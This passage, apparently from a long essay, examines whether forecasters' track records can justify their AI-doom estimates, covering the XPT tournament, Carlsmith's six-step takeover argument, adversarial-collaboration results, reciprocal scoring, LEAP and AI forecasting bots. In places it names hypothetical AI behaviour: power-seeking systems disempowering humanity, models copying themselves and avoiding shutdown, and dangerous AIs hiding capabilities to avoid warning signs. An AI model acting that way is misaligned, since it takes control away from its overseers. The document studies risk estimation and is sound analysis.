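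Actual records have been less lopsided. Across all 38 near-term questions in the XPT, accuracy had no clear link with doom forecasts. The tournament's four AI outcomes, treated as a single surprise, favoured the experts by roughly 3 to 1. A reader who started halfway between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% would be at 1.7%. The AI outcomes would raise this to 2.3% if short-run accuracy were certain to carry over to doom forecasts, and to 2.0% if there were a 50% chance that it did. Even an overwhelming record couldn't raise it above the experts' 3%.

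### Splitting a doom forecast in two

So far *t* has been a single number, but a doom forecast combines at least two beliefs, and a record may say much more about one than the other. If an AI catastrophe requires very capable AI, then

chance of doom = chance of very capable AI × chance of disaster given such AI.

Most resolved AI questions are about benchmarks and other signs of progress, so they mainly bear on whether very capable AI will arrive. Suppose someone raises their estimate of the chance of very capable AI by 2100 from 50% to 90% after years of surprisingly fast progress. If their estimate of the chance of doom given such AI stays the same, their doom forecast rises by a factor of 1.8. But people's estimates of that second chance could easily range from 0.4% to 20%, a fiftyfold difference. With a 90% chance of very capable AI, those estimates give doom forecasts of 0.36% and 18%.

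Real disagreements often look like this. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The sceptics and the worried group gave nearly the same chance of powerful AI. The next table divides each doom forecast by the chance of very capable AI to get the second part, the chance of doom if such AI is built. The rows from the 22-person project are group medians for 2100, while Carlsmith's and his reviewers' are for 2070 and use a different definition of very capable AI.

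| Forecasters | Very capable AI | Existential catastrophe from AI | Implied chance of catastrophe given such AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 22-person project | 90% | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| Worried group in the 22-person project | 88% | 20% | 23% |
| Superforecasters reviewing Carlsmith | 80% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5% | 7.7% |

In both pairs, the people who were less worried about catastrophe thought very capable AI was more likely. AI progress isn't their main disagreement with the more worried people, so a good overall record on progress would support their low doom forecasts less than it might seem to.

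Carlsmith had divided his estimate into six steps, each assuming the ones before it, which makes it possible to see where the disagreement lies.

| Step | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically by 2070 | 80% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 90% | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 58% | 40% |
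| Some of these systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 5% | 40% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic on the first three steps and much more optimistic on the last three. The largest gap, a factor of eight, is on whether AI that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to take control from humanity, and nobody has a track record on that question. Carlsmith saw even less reason to defer to forecasters on the last step, which is partly an ethical question about how bad the loss of control would be.

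The split has its own problems. The superforecasters' median estimates for the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole chain. The product of the medians doesn't have to equal the median for the whole chain, but a reader would have to decide which figure to use. The first part also depends on how very capable AI is defined. In the same project, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence by 2070 was only 40%, half the figure for the AI in Carlsmith's first step.

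The two parts can also affect each other. If AI arrives much sooner than people expected, governments and companies have less time to prepare. Suppose that raises the chance of disaster, given very capable AI, from 5% to 10%. Raising the chance of very capable AI from 50% to 90% would then raise the chance of doom from 2.5% to 9%, a factor of 3.6 instead of 1.8. A record on the pace of AI can therefore matter for the second part too, but only for people who think speed makes disaster more likely.

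Splitting the doom forecast into two parts changes the earlier weighting calculation. Suppose the 2% group multiplies a 50% chance of very capable AI by a 4% chance of disaster if it arrives, while the 20% group multiplies 80% by 25%. Averaging each part separately gives 65% and 14.5%, which multiply to 9.4%. Suppose also that a record on AI progress favours the 20% group by 9 to 1. If that record applies fully to the chance of very capable AI but not at all to the chance of disaster, the first rises to 77% and doom rises to 11.2%. Applying the same record to the whole doom forecast would have raised it from 11% to 18.2%.

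### Which near-term questions say something about danger?

A record would be more useful if it included questions about the second part, such as whether AI systems cause serious harm and how people respond. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned the interviews into 75 questions, then asked eight superforecasters how each answer would change their estimate of the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100.

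They compared the questions by estimating how much a forecaster could expect to learn from each answer, as a share of what the forecaster would learn from knowing whether the catastrophe happens. A question about an event that would completely change a forecaster's mind still scores low if the forecaster thinks the event almost certainly won't happen. The table shows some of the results, including those for three of the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

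| Question | Share of the maximum information |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away important rights or property from many people in a country (by 2030) | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning (by 2030) | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power (by 2050) | 1.59% |
| Popular question: success at aligning superintelligent AI | 0.28% |
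| Popular question: machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Popular question: restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The platforms' questions also covered different subjects, with about 48% of the topics on the acceleration of AI and only 7% on harms. A forecaster could answer many of them well without showing much skill at judging the second part of a doom forecast.

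Eight superforecasters are a very small sample, and they were already relatively sceptical about AI risk. The experts seemed to learn more from questions about alignment and advanced capabilities, while the superforecasters cared more about concrete harms. Even the best question gave only about 6% of the possible information, so most of the uncertainty about doom would remain even if a forecaster got all of these questions right.

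The 22-person project also looked for questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations and not just theoretical arguments, and a no would reassure the worried group. But Jhrosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability didn't seem to matter much to either side.

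In the project's example of an informative answer, a worried person starts with a 25% forecast of catastrophe. Some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. These are large changes, but on the log score, the person would gain only about 5% as much from learning whether the event happens as from learning whether the catastrophe happens.

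If a consistent forecaster gives an incident the probability *c*, the incident can multiply their doom forecast by at most 1/*c*. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts doom at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the doom forecast to one in a thousand after such an attack. These forecasts are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one in a thousand chance of doom after it already makes one in 100,000, ten times the original forecast. The sceptic could go up to one in 10,000 at most, or should have started higher. Asking people how an incident would change their doom forecast can therefore show that the forecast is too low for their other beliefs.

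It isn't always clear which way an incident should move a forecast. The experts in *Conditional Trees* thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems took away many people's rights or property by 2030. This surprised Will Aldred, who commented on the forum post announcing *Conditional Trees*. Such an incident would suggest that AI is more dangerous, but it could also frighten governments and companies into acting, which might lower the overall risk.

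One of the researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts may not have expected this kind of incident to provoke a strong response. In the 22-person project, the worried group said a series of incidents with many deaths or great damage would make them less worried, mostly for Aldred's reason.

Questions about incidents are therefore more useful when they also cover the response. The highest-scoring question in the table required both large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response. A separate question about restrictions on computing power scored very low. A yes to that question alone could point either way, because a restriction could mean that governments are dealing with the danger or that the danger has become too obvious to ignore.

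A forecaster who had correctly predicted several incidents and the responses to them would deserve more trust on the second part than one who had correctly predicted benchmark scores. But such a record could still mislead if the most dangerous systems behave differently from earlier ones. Aldred noted that the most dangerous AIs would probably be good at avoiding warning signs. If so, forecasters who had expected no incidents would score well in years without one, whether AI was safe or had learned to hide what it could do.

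## What can be checked when a doom question cannot be scored?

Even someone who had predicted every AI incident so far would have no score on doom itself. Researchers have therefore looked for other things to check, such as whether a forecast matches other good forecasters' predictions or is consistent with the same person's other forecasts. These checks give forecasters a reason to be careful, but a badly wrong forecast can pass all of them.

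### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasts without waiting for an outcome. The organisers split people with good track records into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The method also works on questions that will never have an answer, such as how many people would have died under a different policy.

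Separate teams can agree on an answer that isn't true, though the hope is that the truth is the easiest one to agree on. Suppose three people get a prize only if they all give the same figure for pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody would gain by being the only one to change their answer. Karger and colleagues show that the low-effort answers stop being worthwhile if everyone knows that at least one person will do the careful work and expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

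That last condition fails badly for AI doom. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person project, two groups studied the question for weeks and still disagreed widely.

Even honest forecasters may shade their answers. Suppose a forecaster's own best estimate is *t*, and they expect the other team's median to be *g*. For a report *f*, they lose α(*f* − *t*)² because they care about the truth and π(*f* − *g*)² because they care about the prize. Their best report is

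*f* = (α*t* + π*g*) / (α + π).

If forecasters expect the other team to agree with them, they report what they believe. But if they think the risk is 5%, expect the other team to say 1%, and care equally about telling the truth and winning the prize, they should report 3%. If they care three times as much about the prize, they should report 2%.

### How well did it work?

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, on subjects such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. In one group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual results would each win $100. In another, the money would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the researchers would pick the winners at random.

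The main measure was a standardised error, scaled so that the control group's average was zero, with lower scores being better. The median score was −0.53 for people paid for accuracy and −0.52 for people paid to match the superforecasters, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.40). The control group did clearly worse, with a median of −0.34. The 17 superforecasters who took part had a median of −0.87.

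On a secondary measure, people paid for accuracy did slightly better than those paid to match superforecasters (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03). But this measure added up the squared distances between the result and five points in a person's forecast range, so it penalised people for giving honestly wide ranges. It therefore doesn't show which group had the better ranges.

This is good evidence that people try about as hard to match good forecasters as to be right, but weaker evidence that the method would work on doom questions. The questions resolved within four weeks, and the superforecasters were competing for a prize for accuracy against actual outcomes, an incentive nobody on either team would have on a doom question.

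The researchers' other study is a better guide. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated US Covid deaths as things stood and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The researchers paid each forecaster for being close to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies' effectiveness similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020, where 1 means identical rankings.

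But the forecasters' combined median for deaths without any new policy was 280,000 in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported about 379,000 deaths in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Readers could not have told from the teams' close agreement about policies that reported deaths in 2021 would be almost three times the forecast.

### Shared bias and published medians

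Forecasters who expect the other team to be biased might report something they don't believe. Karger and colleagues propose recruiting people with strong track records, who should expect each other to be unbiased. For doom, this relies on the transfer argument again, since those records come from short-range questions. The XPT's superforecasters underestimated AI progress as a group. If they share a similar bias about doom, a member who notices it will lose money by correcting for it.

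Publishing the results makes this worse. Participants in a new tournament who are asked to predict superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 can look up the XPT's 0.38%, and copying it would probably score better than weeks of fresh research. A new median close to 0.38% might then show only that people had read the old one.

The method doesn't guarantee agreement either. The XPT used it for questions about years after 2030, and the final extinction forecasts of its superforecasters and AI experts still differed by a factor of eight. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method as a supplement to ordinary scores and argue it would be worth having even if it improved only forecasts one to five years ahead.

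### LEAP's question about 2030

LEAP's first survey shows how easily people can confuse a forecast of opinion with a forecast of events. Experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then estimated what percentage of LEAP's panellists would at that point choose each description as the best match for actual progress. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23% of panellists, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

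These aren't the same thing. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%.

LEAP penalised squared errors, so 24% is this expert's best answer. If LEAP had penalised absolute errors, the best answer would have been 10%, the share of the panel choosing "rapid" in the more likely case. Another expert could also answer 24% while being certain that progress won't be rapid, if they expected 24% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway.

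After titotal and other readers objected, the institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. In the new wording, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But we can't tell from the correction what probability the experts had in mind. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so the 23% may combine answers to different questions.

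The institute asked about a vote because it can count the panel's choices in 2030, while people may never agree on which scenario happened. Some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived when they took the survey, and others found it very ambitious. The mistake affected only one of 18 questions. Still, anyone who tried to score doom forecasts early by asking a future panel how dangerous AI had turned out to be would face the same problem.

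### Do a forecaster's numbers fit together?

Consistency tests need neither an outcome nor a second team. Someone who thinks doom by 2050 is more likely than doom by 2100 has made a mistake, as has someone who thinks extinction from AI is more likely than extinction from any cause. Forecasts about an earlier event allow a stricter test. If *U* is doom and *C* is the earlier event, a person's forecasts should satisfy

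P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* if *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* if not *C*).

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on the 22-person project, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues dropped 13 forecasts (about 2% of the total) because they were logically incoherent.

We can compare forecasts with different deadlines by working out the risk per decade they imply. The XPT superforecasters' medians for AI extinction imply about 0.015% per decade between 2030 and 2050, then 0.07% per decade until 2100. The AI experts' medians imply about 0.54%, then 0.38%. So the superforecasters seem to have expected the danger to grow after 2050, while the experts seem to have expected it to shrink somewhat. Both patterns are possible, so both groups pass this check, even though at least one must be far from the truth.

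Forecasts can be consistent at any level of risk. One person might put the risk at one in a million per decade and another at 5%, and both would be consistent if they gave 0.0007% and 30% for seven decades. If someone's ten-year and century forecasts don't fit together, a consistency check can't show which one to change.

Asking people the same question again can reveal more. Participants in the 22-person project estimated the chance of doom if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the worried group's median was 37%, well above its ordinary forecast. When the researchers asked again and allowed about an hour, the median was 17%, so the same disaster now slightly lowered the group's forecast instead of raising it. One participant's answer was 90% and another's was 6%.

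Researchers can also check whether people change their minds in the way they said they would. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the worried group mostly didn't expect new AI policies to affect their forecasts much. Yet a few of them lowered their forecasts substantially during the project because policymakers had begun to pay attention to AI. McCaslin and colleagues suggest running this check on the questions from *Conditional Trees* as they start to resolve in 2030. It would test how well forecasters understand their own reasoning, but not whether they are right about AI.

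### Events that should change people's minds

Forecasts of the earlier events in *Conditional Trees* and the 22-person project can be scored. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 interview questions with ten popular ones from forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Metaculus has since opened four of the best questions to the public, and users can also forecast doom assuming each event does or doesn't happen.

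Rosenberg and colleagues measured how informative a question is by how much its answer should improve a person's log score on doom. Someone who puts the chance of doom at *p* expects a log score of

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln(*p*) − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

At 20%, this is 0.500. Suppose this person gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. They would raise their doom forecast to 28% if it did and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The log score they expect after learning the answer is

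0.35 × *H*(0.28) + 0.65 × *H*(0.157) = 0.490.

The answer therefore removes about 2% of their uncertainty, which is typical of the questions that the worried group found most useful.

This measures only how informative forecasters think a question is. A forecaster who is wrong about how an AI disaster would start will rate the wrong warning signs as informative, and the error won't show up in the calculation.

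### What the two sides agreed on

The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Participants held about 35 moderated video calls and worked with the researchers to suggest about 250 events that might change someone's mind. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

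Neither group's median forecast moved much. The sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk was getting after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments can't explain much of the drop.

The worried group's failure to persuade the sceptics would be stronger evidence against its case if the sceptics sometimes accepted arguments with many theoretical steps. They tended to distrust such arguments, so they might have rejected a sound one too. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gave the failure more weight, and thought it was an extremely strong sign that the case was weak. The commenter argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the superforecasters had little to lose by accepting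 this one.

The next table shows each group's median forecasts for some of the events. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: doom if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: doom if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
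| At least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their doom forecasts | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers officially go to war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
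| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The METR question comes closest to a warning sign that both sides accept. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' median forecast tenfold, though they think such a finding very unlikely. The worried group's median forecast barely changes with the answer, but its members individually expected to learn more than that suggests, and the question was among the most informative for them.

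Each side would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. The sceptics cared about superforecasters' opinions but not those of alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. The worried group cared about both, but more about the researchers. Questions about whether these groups will change their minds can be scored, but they have the same weakness as reciprocal scoring. If the superforecasters share a mistake, a sceptic who waits for them to become worried will keep making it until they correct it.

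Neither side expected mathematics to matter much. The sceptics thought AI was more likely to solve new problems than the worried group did, and the worried group would have become slightly less worried if it had. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which badly surprised many forecasters. But by these participants' own account, the proof shouldn't do much to settle their argument about doom.

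A much larger disagreement should become visible well before 2100. The researchers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, and the median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. If people are still clearly in charge in 2060, the worried group's median answer will have been wrong about the timing, although the danger could still lie ahead.

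### The questions due in 2030

The XPT's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, which will be the first chance to score participants on forecasts made about eight years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether the most accurate forecasters at that range hold different views about existential risk from the other participants, as it did with the first results.

One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of AI, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1. On the METR question, a yes would favour the worried group by 25 to 1, and a no would favour the sceptics by about 1.3 to 1. Several years without alarming news should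 therefore move a reader only a little towards the less worried side, unless many such questions resolve no and are reasonably independent.

Other questions cover spending on computer research, the share of people in work or looking for it, and software's share of the US economy. These test whether forecasters understand how AI affects the world, which benchmark scores don't show. But some questions are about global temperatures and renewable energy, and others can't help anyone choose between the groups because the groups agreed. For example, both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each.

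Eight years is also only about a tenth of the time between the XPT and 2100. If the most accurate forecasters in 2030 turn out to share a view of doom, that would be more relevant than the results from 2025. It would still not settle how much being right about AI in 2030 should count towards trust in a forecast for 2100, a question the Forecasting Research Institute raised about its 22-person project.

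### Can AI forecasters close the gap?

AI systems can forecast much faster than people, and the best are now about as accurate on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on ForecastBench, which Epoch AI describes as a mixture of questions from prediction markets and questions generated from economic, financial and conflict databases. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For Cassi AI's system, the p-value for the difference was 0.41.

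Metaculus contests support the same conclusion. In Wilson's results for summer 2026, the best bots as a team nearly tied with the professionals, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard is public.

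Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The institute that runs ForecastBench planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Dominus (2026) raises a different problem in *The copier line*. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions. By 11 August 2026, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test had scored worse than that price, and none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. A system that copied the price would therefore have done very well. For doom by 2100, the nearest thing to a price is the forecasts whose accuracy is in question.

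The benchmark also doesn't yet test long horizons much. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. If an AI system matches superforecasters on such questions, its doom forecast deserves about as much trust as theirs, with the same doubts about whether short-range skill carries over to long-range questions.

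The main advantage of AI systems is that they can answer enormous numbers of questions. It might take 110,000 shared questions to show that a forecaster overstates the chance of rare events, and an AI system could answer them all. But someone would still have to find that many independent events with known outcomes, and few of them would have much to do with AI.

Researchers can also test a model on past events, as long as it has no information from after the supposed date of the forecast. This is hard to ensure, because the model may have read about the outcome in training or find it through a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* doesn't accept such tests as conclusive evidence that any bot has matched superforecasters, partly because of these leaks.

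Long horizons make the problem much worse. To test forecasts 25 years ahead, researchers would need a model trained only on text from before about 2001. For 75 years, the cutoff would be about 1951. Such a model would have much less text to learn from than current models do, so we might learn little about current models from its successes and failures. It would also be tested against the same single history as every other model, so running it many times wouldn't show whether its estimate of the risk of nuclear war was too high.

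Agreement between AI systems wouldn't add much evidence either. Copies of one model share its mistakes, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. That text probably includes the XPT's medians, Carlsmith's estimate and years of argument about both, so a model's doom forecast may partly repeat the human forecasts it is meant to check.
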